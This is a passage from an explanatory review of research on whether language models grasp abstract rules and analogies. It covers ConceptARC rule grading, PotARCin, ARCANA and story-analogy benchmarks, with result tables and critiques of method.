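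Success across a group of puzzles is better evidence than success on one. Suppose a solver has no grasp of sameness but has tricks that work on 30% of the puzzles. If its successes are independent, it will get at least eight of the ten right only about once in 600 attempts. But they won't be independent if one trick works on many of the puzzles, so the puzzles also need to be varied. For example, copying the test grid unchanged solves a few ConceptARC items but fails on the others.

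With three guesses per grid, people averaged 91% across the concepts, compared with 51% for the winning program from the 2020 ARC contest and 19% for GPT-4. Many human errors were near misses. One person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original, which suggests they understood copying but made a mistake in doing it.

### Grading the rules that models state

By 2025, models had caught up with people on accuracy. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on the 480 grids: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. (The study first appeared in October 2025 under a different title and was later revised.) Each model had one attempt per grid to give an answer and state a rule in words. It received the puzzle either as text, with a digit for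 each colour, or as an image. In some runs it could also write and run Python code.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Text with Python | Image | Image with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

In the 2023 study, people saw images and got 73% right on their first attempt. More reasoning helped o3 with text, but it helped with images only when o3 also had Python. The models often used Python to run image-analysis software, which partly made up for their trouble reading the grids. Some errors were only failures to follow instructions. Claude's score would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format had counted.

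The team then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle was built around. A correct but unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. One researcher graded each rule and a second reviewed it. In a separate check, four people graded the same 192 rules independently, and each pair agreed on an average of 85% of the rules.

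One puzzle shows a row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. o3 stated that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These invented rows show when the two rules agree:

| Row, with colours as digits | Middle colour | Answer by Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 4 2 2 | 4 | 4 |
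| 3 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 3 8 | 3 | 5 |

In the first row, 4 occurs less often than any other value. In the second, all three values occur once, and 5 is both the second smallest and the one in the middle. The rules give different answers in the third row. Claude's rule depends on the arbitrary digits assigned to the colours, but it fitted the puzzle's examples and gave the right answer on the test grid.

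The next table covers only correct grids. The models worked at medium effort with text and Python.

| | Intended rule | Correct but unintended | Wrong rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

A solver can produce the correct grid by luck while using the wrong rule. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line along the top and a line down the right side, so a solver that missed the intended rule would still be correct about half the time.

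Almost a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to grade. Of the rest, 9% did not capture the intended abstraction, compared with 27% of o3's rules. People tended to write about objects, shapes and lines, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

### Why accuracy misled in both directions

Models sometimes stated the intended rule and then produced the wrong grid. The shares below include those cases, so they show how often a model found the intended rule across all 480 items. The text shares are calculated from the study's percentages, and Beger and colleagues report the image shares. All the runs used medium effort and Python.

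| | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, image | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, image | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text input, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 points. It did not overstate how often Claude did, because Claude often stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong. On text, o3 was far more accurate than Claude, but the two models found the intended rule equally often.

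When the tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated how well all three models inferred the rules. A model that infers the rule "remove the top and bottom objects" still fails if its answer has one row too many. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. The researchers found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

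There is no equivalent total for people, since the 2023 study asked for a rule only after a correct answer. The comparison of correct answers is also not quite fair, because people saw colours while the models received digits, which can prompt rules about numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use the same shortcuts if they were given digits, but nobody has tested this. The results for o3 without Python suggest that the format matters. About a fifth of its correct answers to text puzzles came with unintended rules, compared with only about 4 of its 59 correct answers to image puzzles. However, the image puzzles it solved may just have been the easiest ones. In response to the concern about format, the researchers say that they are questioning whether high scores show humanlike abstraction, and that developers report those scores on text.

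The grades also describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies. When the team ran each model three times on 48 items, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54–56% of the items. Across all its runs with text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the items. It could find most of the intended rules, but it did not reliably choose them over other rules that fitted.

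All three models date from 2025, and the study did not test newer ones.

### Are the stated rules the ones the models used?

A model could state a rule that differs from the method it used to find the answer. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with its accompanying grid, whether or not the grid was correct. Excluding answers they could not assess, the rule and grid matched in 92–98% of cases with text and 94–97% with images.

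This excludes rules that have nothing to do with the answer, but it can't always identify the rule that produced the answer. For the row 3 5 8, "take the middle colour" and "take the second smallest" both give 5, so either statement would match. Wrong answers are better evidence, because a model that states an odd rule and then makes exactly the mistake that rule would produce probably used the rule or something close to it. When the tasks were presented as text, more than half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples.

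Another approach is to see whether a model can use its rule for other purposes. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the "Potemkin understanding" tests of Mancoridis and colleagues to ARC. (Mitchell lists this paper and the one on performance and competence for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.) As well as solving the ordinary puzzle, a model has to use the rule in five ways:

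- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** given an output grid, find an input that would produce it.

The researchers tested five models, most at low reasoning effort, on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training puzzles and 50 new puzzles of their own. They checked the answers with programs that encode the correct rules.

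| Model | Public puzzles, right grid | Public puzzles, all five uses | New puzzles, right grid | New puzzles, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Some of the drop on the public puzzles is expected because passing all five tests is harder than passing one. GPT-5.4 passed each test between 74% and 85% of the time. If its passes had been independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of puzzles, which is less than the 46.6% it achieved.

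The researchers therefore compared five different tests with five repeats of the same kind of test, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test once. The five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and the five repeats did so in 20.2%. Most of these failures thus reflect general unreliability, and a smaller share reflect difficulty with particular uses of the rule. Even so, the models rank differently when they have to use the rule in all five ways. Kimi produced the fewest correct grids, but on this stricter measure it did better than MiniMax and about as well as Claude.

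PotARCin also tests whether models contradict rules that they have stated correctly. When a model's program solved all of the puzzle's own examples, the researchers compared the program with the model's other answers. On the public puzzles, the program agreed with 99.1% of the model's right answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. The second figure was almost certain to be low, so it is less damning than it sounds. A correct program can't agree with a wrong answer, so the two can agree only if the program has a flaw that the puzzle's examples did not reveal.

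It is more informative to ask how often a model made mistakes elsewhere after writing a working program. The study's counts, pooled over the five models, give these error rates:

| Use of the rule | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one pair | 7% | 19% |
| Inventing a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Finding an input | 10% | 30% |

On the new puzzles, models that could write the rule as a program still failed to produce a valid example of it two times in five. A person who had written the program would be expected to do better, although the study did not measure people on the five uses. (Its only human check was that at least one member of the team, other than the author, could solve each new puzzle.)

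The model used the rule in a separate conversation each time, so it could not see its program while answering the other questions. It may have worked out a different rule the second time, as the models often seemed to do in the repeated ConceptARC runs. The contradictions are therefore good evidence that models do not reliably arrive at the same rule, but weaker evidence that the rule a model states alongside an answer is not the one it used to get that answer.

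### When an unintended rule is still an abstraction

A rule that no person would think of may still be general. In one ConceptARC puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this among the unintended rules because it uses connections between neighbouring cells rather than the idea of one shape containing another. But being able to reach the edge without crossing a closed shape is close to a definition of being outside it, so the rule would work for shapes of every size and colour.

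Other unintended rules are much narrower. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver must find the shape at the bottom of the stack. Claude chose the colour that fills the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because a partly covered shape has pieces missing, but it would fail if the shape on top were a thin hollow frame. The rule would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids, so a solver could pass them without any idea of one thing lying on another. The variety of puzzles in a concept group is meant to catch such cases.

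"Unintended" therefore covers both rules that would transfer widely and rules that would barely transfer, and the study does not count them separately. Its grades measure how often models use the concepts people use. Beger and colleagues argue that sharing these concepts matters because people need to understand AI systems and work with them, but they accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable in areas such as protein research. The grades do not show whether an unfamiliar rule is general, but changing the surface features of the problems can help to test this.

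In one such test of GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the ten digits that represent colours in the public ARC puzzles with symbols such as `!` and `&`. The intended rules still work after this change, but a rule that sorts colours by their number does not. Average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the digits. However, the trial was preliminary, and they did not separately check whether the model could read grids of symbols as easily as grids of digits.

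Another approach is to test a rule on more grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced a puzzle generator that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the layout may be a yellow rectangle with red cells inside and around it, and the action may be to turn cells green. Selecting the cells inside the rectangle makes a puzzle about inside and outside, while selecting the cells above some object makes one about above and below. The team produced 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, with ten test grids per puzzle.

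The tests covered only open models with up to about 120 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial models. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. A test with a single grid per puzzle would not have revealed this inconsistency.

A model that solves some of a puzzle's grids but not others may have a rule that works only on some of them, or it may have the right rule and sometimes misapply it. A solver that knew every rule but got one grid in 20 wrong would complete all ten grids for only 60% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5's 23% is well below that, but without the model's stated rules it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from bad rules and how much from mistakes in applying them.

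Performance also varied by concept. Qwen3.5 solved 83% of the grids about finding a centre, 40% of those about order and 33% of those about counting. Counting may have been harder partly because the generator displays the totals as coloured bars drawn over the grid.

The team trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the examples in the new puzzles. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each rule, and for 58% when given 24. The more examples there are, the less likely a narrow rule is to fit them all.

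### Looking inside the models

A model's stated rules and its answers to extra grids are both behaviour, but researchers can also examine what happens inside the network. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which a series of layers then revises. If the model represents a relation abstractly, problems that share the relation might produce similar vectors even when they look different.

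Similar vectors are only correlational evidence, since the model may not use the similarity. To show that it does, an experimenter has to alter the vectors or switch off part of the network and see whether the answer changes. Three studies from 2026 provide different mixtures of these two kinds of evidence: Mondorf and colleagues' study of ConceptARC puzzles, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues), and *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors).

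| Study | Model | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minegishi and colleagues | A one-layer network trained from scratch | Changed the training data and settings | Causal |
| Minegishi and colleagues | The same network | Tracked its vectors during training | Mainly correlational |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Compared vectors from layer to layer | Correlational |
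| Mondorf and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3.5-27B | Measured distances between vectors | Correlational |
| Nordfors | Qwen3.8-27B | Switched off chosen neurons | Causal, on selected texts |
| Nordfors | 30 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Mapped neurons by what they respond to | Correlational |

### A small network that learns analogies

Minegishi and colleagues trained a network on facts about two sets of made-up items. Within each set, numbered relations link the items, and the links in the second set copy those in the first. Here is a smaller version:

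- In the first set, relation 17 links A to B, and relation 42 links B to C.
- In the second set, relation 17 links P to Q, and relation 42 links Q to R.
- A corresponds to P, and B corresponds to Q.

R corresponds to C because it has the same place in its set as C has in the other. Nothing else about R resembles C, so matching them fits Gentner's account of analogy. In the full experiment, each set usually had ten items, and every item was linked to every other item in its set. The researchers held back 10% of the correspondences as a test, which is a single pair when each set has ten items.

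The network first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two links that it had not seen together, and finally learned to name the held-out counterparts. This last ability did not appear when there were only 100 different relations, perhaps because the items' roles were then too hard to tell apart. Moderate weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's parameters small, made the ability appear sooner, but very strong weight decay prevented it. Making the network larger did not reliably help, although deeper networks recovered once the researchers adjusted the learning rate. The researchers changed one condition at a time, so these are causal findings about what the network needs in order to learn.

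To see how the trained network finds a counterpart, they tracked three quantities during training. The first measures how far apart corresponding items are. If **h**ᵢ is the vector for item *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 when items *i* and *j* correspond and 0 otherwise, then

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖².

This sum of squared distances is called the Dirichlet energy. The real vectors have 128 numbers, but two are enough to show the idea:

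1. Early in training, C might be at (2, 1) and R at (5, 5). Their squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25.
2. Training moves the two sets into matching arrangements. R is now at (2, 3), so the squared distance is 4. Similarly, A is at (1, 4) and P at (1, 6).
3. The symbol that means "the counterpart of" has its own vector, (0, 2). When the network reads C followed by this symbol, attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, brings C's vector to the symbol's position.
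4. The network adds the two vectors: (2, 1) + (0, 2) = (2, 3). This is where R is, so the network answers R.

The same addition takes A to P. Once the two sets line up, the step learned from A and B also works for C, even though the network never saw C paired with R. In the experiment, the energy fell before the network could name held-out counterparts, and attention to the source item tended to rise before then too. As accuracy improved, the arrow from each item to its counterpart came to point in the same direction as the symbol's vector.

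The researchers then gave similar puzzles to Gemma 2, with the facts in the prompt. They measured the energy at each layer and used the logit lens, which reads off the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. In the later layers, corresponding items moved closer together as the right answer became more likely. Llama models showed a similar pattern, as did tests with analogies in ordinary language.

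This correlation is suggestive but doesn't establish cause. The energy also depends on the length of the vectors, so it can change for reasons unrelated to how well the sets line up. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their account of the mechanism rests on correlations, and call for experiments that alter the vectors directly. The puzzles are also much tidier than most analogies, since the two sets match almost perfectly and a special symbol marks when the network should look for a counterpart. In further tests, the network sometimes succeeded without the symbol, and its performance fell as the match became less exact.

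### Do similar puzzles produce similar vectors?

Mondorf and colleagues studied which kinds of similarity between puzzles are reflected in the internal representations of larger models. They recorded the model's vector for a puzzle just after the model had processed the third example, when it had all the information needed to infer the rule. They averaged the vectors from eight different sets of examples of the same rule to reduce the effect of particular grids.

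They then picked a puzzle, a second that shared some label with it and a third that did not, and checked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. If the label made no difference, the second puzzle would be closer half the time. In Qwen3.5-27B, when the shared label was an action, such as recolouring or moving objects, the second puzzle was closer 73.4% of the time at the peak, in layer 39. At that layer, the figure was 64.5% for a shared ConceptARC concept and only 57.7% for a shared way of selecting objects.

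Visual similarity seems to explain only part of the figure for actions. When the team compared only puzzles with similar layouts, colours and sizes, the figure fell slightly, from 73.4% to 71.6%. Visual features alone gave about 60%. The model therefore seems to represent what a rule does to objects, even across puzzles that look quite different. It shows much less sign of grouping puzzles by ideas such as "inside" or "above", which mostly determine which objects the rule selects.

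The model may still have those ideas. The method compares whole vectors, so an idea that affects only a small part of each vector would hardly change the distances. The team also did not alter the vectors, so the grouping by action may play no part in solving the puzzles.

### Switching off a pattern

Nordfors did intervene, in a study of general patterns that people recognise in many fields, such as a tipping point, where a small change past some threshold transforms a whole system. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million neurons, Nordfors identified a set of neurons for each of several patterns and another for each of several topics. A neuron here is one unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

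The test went as follows:

1. The model reads a text and names the pattern and the topic. For a text about a collapsing ecosystem, it named "critical transition" and "ecosystem resilience".
2. Nordfors sets the neurons for the tipping point to zero, about 4% of the total, and asks again. The model now gave the pattern as "the Dunning-Kruger effect" and the topic as "ecological nonsense".
3. Nordfors restores those neurons and switches off the ones for ecology. The model named the pattern as a "critical phenomenon" but gave the topic as biophysics.
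4. As a control, Nordfors switches off at least as many random neurons. The answers still named the right pattern and topic.

Neuropsychologists call removing one ability while leaving another, and then the reverse, a double dissociation, and it is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a correlation. The same tipping-point neurons had this effect on texts in five fields, including politics and cell biology. Another pattern, spontaneous synchronisation, disappeared from texts in Chinese and Japanese as well as English.

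The evidence is still thin. The paper shows 14 texts covering four patterns, and Nordfors both wrote the test texts and chose which to show. Switching off a pattern's neurons removed the pattern on most of the texts, but removing it while keeping the topic was less common. The paper gives no rates. Nordfors released the sets of neurons so that others can repeat the test, but does not explain how they were found.

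Some of the published answers are also less clear-cut than their grades suggest. Without the tipping-point neurons, the model called the ecosystem text fabricated, which looks more like general confusion than the loss of one idea. For a text about preprint servers, where popularity attracts more users, the model at first named "network effects", then named a "self-feeding loop" when the "winner takes all" neurons were off. Nordfors counts this as a loss of the pattern, though the second answer still describes much of it.

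Nordfors also suggests that separating patterns from topics is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence. The experiment is too narrow to test this, because naming the pattern in a text requires recognition but not transfer. A fairer test would switch off the tipping-point neurons and check whether the model could still use information about one collapsing system to make a prediction about another.

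*Analogical reasoning inside large language models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), which Nordfors cites, found compact vectors for verbal relations, such as the one between a word and its opposite. These vectors were in attention heads, the components that carry out attention, while Nordfors's neurons are in the other main part of each layer. The findings are compatible, since a model could use both parts to handle a relation.

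None of these experiments has yet connected a model's stated rule with its internal workings. As a step towards this, Mondorf and colleagues propose pushing a puzzle's vector towards those for another action and checking whether the model then applies that action. Researchers could try something similar on puzzles like the row of colours. If changing the vectors that represent digit order altered the kind of answer Claude gave, but changing those that represent position did not, Claude would probably have been using the rule it stated.

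## Do models transfer between distant domains?

ARC puzzles and letter-string problems test transfer within a single domain, from one grid to another or one string to another. Far transfer is harder because the source and target have no surface similarity to help the solver connect them. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed a hint to apply a story about a fortress to a problem about a tumour, because the two look so different. Surface similarity can also mislead, if the solver remembers or is offered something that looks like the target but works differently. A solver that relies on resemblance will then do worse than chance.

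The answer depends largely on whether the tester supplies the source or the solver has to retrieve one from memory. In the letter-string problems, the source is printed beside the target, whereas the students who were given no hint had to recall it themselves. Tests with stories usually supply the source, but ARCANA, a recent set of grid puzzles, does not.

### Physics and cats on a grid

For *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) created 200 puzzles in the ARC format whose rules imitate real objects and events, such as pulleys, candles burning on a cake and the Doppler effect. Among the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, they found only two that resembled something physical this clearly, and both involved water.

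They made the puzzles roughly as follows:

1. Choose something familiar, such as melting ice.
2. Keep the few concepts that matter and drop the rest. For ice, they kept what makes it melt and how much water results, but ignored the difference in density between ice and water.
3. Draw the result as pairs of grids, sometimes adding a complication such as the passage of time.
4. Look for other rules that fit the examples, and add or change examples to exclude them.
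5. Carry the same concepts over to another object and start again. A puzzle about rings threaded on a column led in this way to the one about candles on a cake.

In one puzzle, ice melts only if it touches hot water, and the ice and hot water together become the same number of cells of cold water. In the small invented version below, I is ice, H is hot water, C is cold water, and the edges of the grid are the walls of a container.

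```
             Input          Output

Example 1    . I I .        . . . .
             . I I .        C C C C
             H H H H        C C C C

Example 2    . I I .        . I I .
             . I I .        . I I .
             C C C C        C C C C

Test         . . I .        ?
             . . I .
             . . I .
             . . I .
             H H H H
             H H H H
```

The rule "if there is any H, fill the bottom two rows with C" fits both examples but fails on the test, where four cells of ice and eight of hot water make twelve of cold water, which fill three rows. Someone who thinks of ice in a glass has a reason to expect the amount to stay the same and the surface to be level. But a solver could also notice that the number of filled cells never changes, without thinking of ice. Chen and colleagues accept that their most abstract puzzle, which imitates Kepler's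 second law of planetary motion, can be solved in a similar way, by keeping an area constant. A correct grid therefore doesn't prove that the solver used an analogy.

### People and models on ARCANA

Eighty undergraduates in China attempted the puzzles, with at least six people assigned to each puzzle. They had one attempt per puzzle and described what it reminded them of. Of their 1,659 answers, 58% were exactly right and another 11% had a small slip, such as one misplaced cell. For 93.5% of the puzzles, at least two people gave an exactly right answer.

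The researchers tested four models from late 2025. Each answered every puzzle six times from text alone and six times with pictures and a prompt that mentioned a possible real-world analogy. The last column below shows how often a model named a suitable analogy when prompted for one.

| | One answer exactly right | At least one of 12 answers exactly right | Suitable analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.0% | 48.3% | 79.5% |
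| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.6% | 29.2% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.4% | 18.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 37.5% |
| People | 58.4% | | |

The paper's main comparison is between twelve attempts by a model and one by a person, and GPT-5.2 scores ten points lower than people. When each gets one attempt, the gap is 41 points.

Not all of that difference comes from analogy. People could copy, rotate and mirror parts of a grid with drawing tools and had up to 120 hours to finish, whereas the models had to write out every cell and could not run code. Incomplete or missing answers counted as wrong. The models also ran at their default settings and used very different numbers of tokens. Claude used about 14,000 per answer and GPT-5.2 about 48,000, though Grok used the most and came third.

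Chen and colleagues suggest that finding the analogy is a bottleneck. In the three pulley puzzles, Gemini always found it and solved two-thirds of the items, while GPT-5.2 never found it and solved none. People's odds of producing a correct grid were also about 26 times as high when their description was right. However, the grader, one of the authors, counted a description as right if it captured the core of the rule, so this is partly a link between knowing the rule and applying it. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini's main difficulty seems to have come after it found an analogy. It described a suitable one for 183 of the 200 puzzles (presumably in at least one of six attempts) but produced exact answers to fewer than a third.

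A general hint about a real-world analogy, given together with pictures, made little difference. GPT-5.2's accuracy per answer rose from 15.9% to 18.2%, and Gemini's fell from 9.2% to 8.0%. Either the hint or the pictures could have hidden an effect of the other.

ARCANA also lacks a comparison set of puzzles whose rules are equally complex but have no real-world source. Without one, nobody can calculate a transfer gap or tell how much of the difficulty comes from the distance between the domains. In the trial that replaced digits with symbols, GPT-5.2 solved only 23% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in their original digit form, so the difficulty of grid puzzles alone may explain its trouble with ARCANA.

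### Where the models failed

Some wrong answers were nearly correct. In one, Gemini shifted the top of a tower of cups one column to the right, leaving a break in the picture that a person would probably notice. Counting answers with such small errors as correct raises Gemini's score over twelve attempts from 29% to 43%, but raises GPT-5.2's by only three percentage points.

Other failures began with what the model saw in the grid. One puzzle requires the solver to find the true cat among similar patterns and colour its eyes, ears and tail red. On the three animal puzzles, people were right 92% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini each solved one. With the puzzle about the moon and tides, Gemini identified "the lunar cycle and its effect on tides", but only when it had the picture. GPT-5.2's best description was "Yellow controls a 2-row tide shift of the blue sea", which stays close to the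 grid. (These scores forgive small slips.)

Gemini also mentioned gravity in its explanations for 59 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 7 for people and 13 for GPT-5.2, sometimes when gravity had nothing to do with the rule. However, some models matched or beat the average person in a few categories that depend mostly on moving shapes precisely.

To improve on these results, the researchers built ConceptSIR, a system based on an idea from Copycat called concept slippage. Suppose abc becomes abd, and the solver has to change xyz in the same way. The letter z has no successor. But abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it, so "successor" can slip to its opposite, "predecessor", and "last letter" to "first letter", giving wyz. ConceptSIR tries to get similar flexibility from language models:

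1. Gemini suggests real-world sources based on the puzzle's colours, shapes, changes and overall appearance, then moves from these to related ideas.
2. GPT-5.2 turns each idea into a program and runs it on the examples.
3. The system revises programs that fail, borrowing from the best one so far or adding a missing idea. For beads falling into a container, it had to add that beads pile up.
4. When a program fits every example, Gemini checks whether its answer to the test looks sensible.

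The last step caught a program for the candle puzzle that fitted all the examples but deleted the candles from the test grid. ConceptSIR then revised the program so that each candle burned down by a fixed number of cells.

ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen mostly for being hard. GPT-5.2 had solved seven of these nine at least once in its twelve attempts, so ConceptSIR solved two that GPT-5.2 had not. It was more reliable than a single answer from GPT-5.2, which was right about 21% of the time on these puzzles, but each ConceptSIR run involved several programs and up to five rounds of revision. Without a comparison that gives the models as much computing but no suggested analogies, the improvement could come from the repeated checking rather than the analogies.

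### When the wrong story looks right

Stories make it easier to vary the surface separately from the structure. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of about 1,100 problems in which the solver reads a story and chooses which of two others is analogous to it. Only the right one illustrates the same proverb as the first story, such as "no pain, no gain". Each candidate is either near, with similar characters, places or actions to the first story, or far, with few of these in common.

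In one problem, an overworked employee keeps at it and earns a raise. The right match is about a couple who come through a break-up, while the wrong one is about another problem at work, which ends in rejection. Anyone who chooses the story that looks more similar will be wrong. The four combinations are about equally common, so it is easy to work out how a solver would do if it used nothing but surface resemblance:

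| Right story | Wrong story | Accuracy from resemblance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 100% |
| Near | Near | 50% |
| Far | Far | 50% |
| Far | Near | 0% |

Such a solver would average 75% when the right story is near and 25% when it is far. A score below 50% on far analogies therefore suggests that surface similarity is misleading the solver. In 2023, Sourati and colleagues found that language models could mostly recognise near analogies, but that GPT-4 scored below chance on far ones without worked examples. Worked examples and written reasoning helped, but even then the best model scored only about halfway between chance and humans.

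### Mapping stories by their abstractions

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, by Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), tested whether models do better if a separate program compares the stories. Gentner's theory requires a description of the relations in each story, which ordinary text does not provide, so the researchers had a language model list the events in each story and describe each one more generally. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" became "workload", and "Johnny's boss offered a raise" became "reward".

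The program then matches events between stories. For events 1 and 2 of one story, described by vectors **x**₁ and **x**₂, and two events of another, described by **y**₁ and **y**₂, it calculates

score = ½ [cos(**x**₁, **y**₁) + cos(**x**₂, **y**₂)],

where the cosine is close to 1 when two descriptions have similar meanings. It starts from the best-scoring pairs and adds others as long as no event has two partners. The story with the highest total wins.

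The table compares this method with asking the models to match the events themselves. Both models have about 8 billion parameters. The first row is the calculated score for surface resemblance alone.

| Method | Qwen3, near | Qwen3, far | Llama 3.1, near | Llama 3.1, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance alone | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Program matches the original events | 67% | 24% | 66% | 20% |
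| Program matches the general descriptions | 67% | 46% | 64% | 46% |
| Model matches events, answers at once | 52% | 52% | 76% | 42% |
| Model matches events, reasons in writing | 79% | 42% | 75% | 41% |

Matching the original events gives almost the pattern expected from resemblance alone. Describing the events in general terms roughly doubles accuracy on far analogies and barely lowers it on near ones. But this only brings the far score close to 50%, so the gain comes mostly from being misled less often. With these descriptions, accuracy never exceeded 42% in the hardest combination, a far analogy with a near distractor. One reason is that the vectors still reflect wording, so "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" get similar vectors although they are opposites.

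Reducing each story to a single general phrase worked better, and Qwen3 then scored above chance in all four combinations. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that this method suits the way the dataset was made, since one phrase about a whole story is close to a proverb.

Instructions mattered as much as distance. Qwen3 scored 88% on near analogies and 47% on far ones when it read ordinary sentences and had to find the stories' shared message. When it received lists of events and had to match them, it scored 52% on both. The researchers conclude that finding a message differs from mapping a structure, and that models may find messages by learned shortcuts. Another possibility is that the matching instruction was too confusing for a small model, since 52% is about chance.

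Their criticism of the benchmarks is more serious. In the proverb dataset, two stories can count as analogous even though their events run in opposite directions, as with a story about faithful children and one about unfaithful children. The stories share a moral, but a solver that carefully matches events and outcomes will reject the pair. Some failures on far analogies may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as an analogy.

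StoryAnalogy, another dataset, has the opposite problem. One item matches "The judge made a sentence for the crime" with "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease", so a system can find the answer by matching the grammar. In a preliminary trial, a method that compared graphs of the sentences' structure got about 60% right, versus 46% for the main system and 25% for guessing.

### Larger models on the same stories

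Results from models with 8 billion parameters are little evidence of how the leading models perform. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave stories from the same dataset to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The usual choice between two stories had proved too easy in early trials, so they asked each model to score how well 20 candidates matched a given story. Both models ranked a story with the right proverb above one with the wrong proverb 89% of the time. Two small Llama models scored 45% and 49%, no better than chance. Classifiers trained on the vectors inside a small Llama model also did poorly, so the model did not seem to have knowledge that a better question would have revealed.

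Both the correct and incorrect candidates included near and far stories, but McGovern and colleagues give no separate scores for them. If the four combinations were equally common and all of a model's errors fell in the hardest one, the model would still be right on about 56% of those comparisons, which is above chance. Unless some combinations were much more common than others, the two large models were not simply choosing the story that looked most similar.

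The models may have had other advantages. The dataset has been public since 2023, so they may have trained on it, and the proverbs that determine the correct answers are common on the web. A model trained on thousands of stories illustrating "no pain, no gain" can match new stories to that proverb without comparing them with each other. This still requires an abstraction, but one that many people have already put into words.

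These tests also check only whether the solver recognises the matching story, not whether it can use that story as the doctor had to use the general's plan. *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training* (Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards testing use with its Narrative Abstraction Benchmark. A model has to choose the ending that fits a story's proverb over a plausible one of similar length that does not. In the paper, a small model trained on examples together with abstract versions of them forgot less and generalised better than one trained on the examples alone.

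### Languages that nobody speaks

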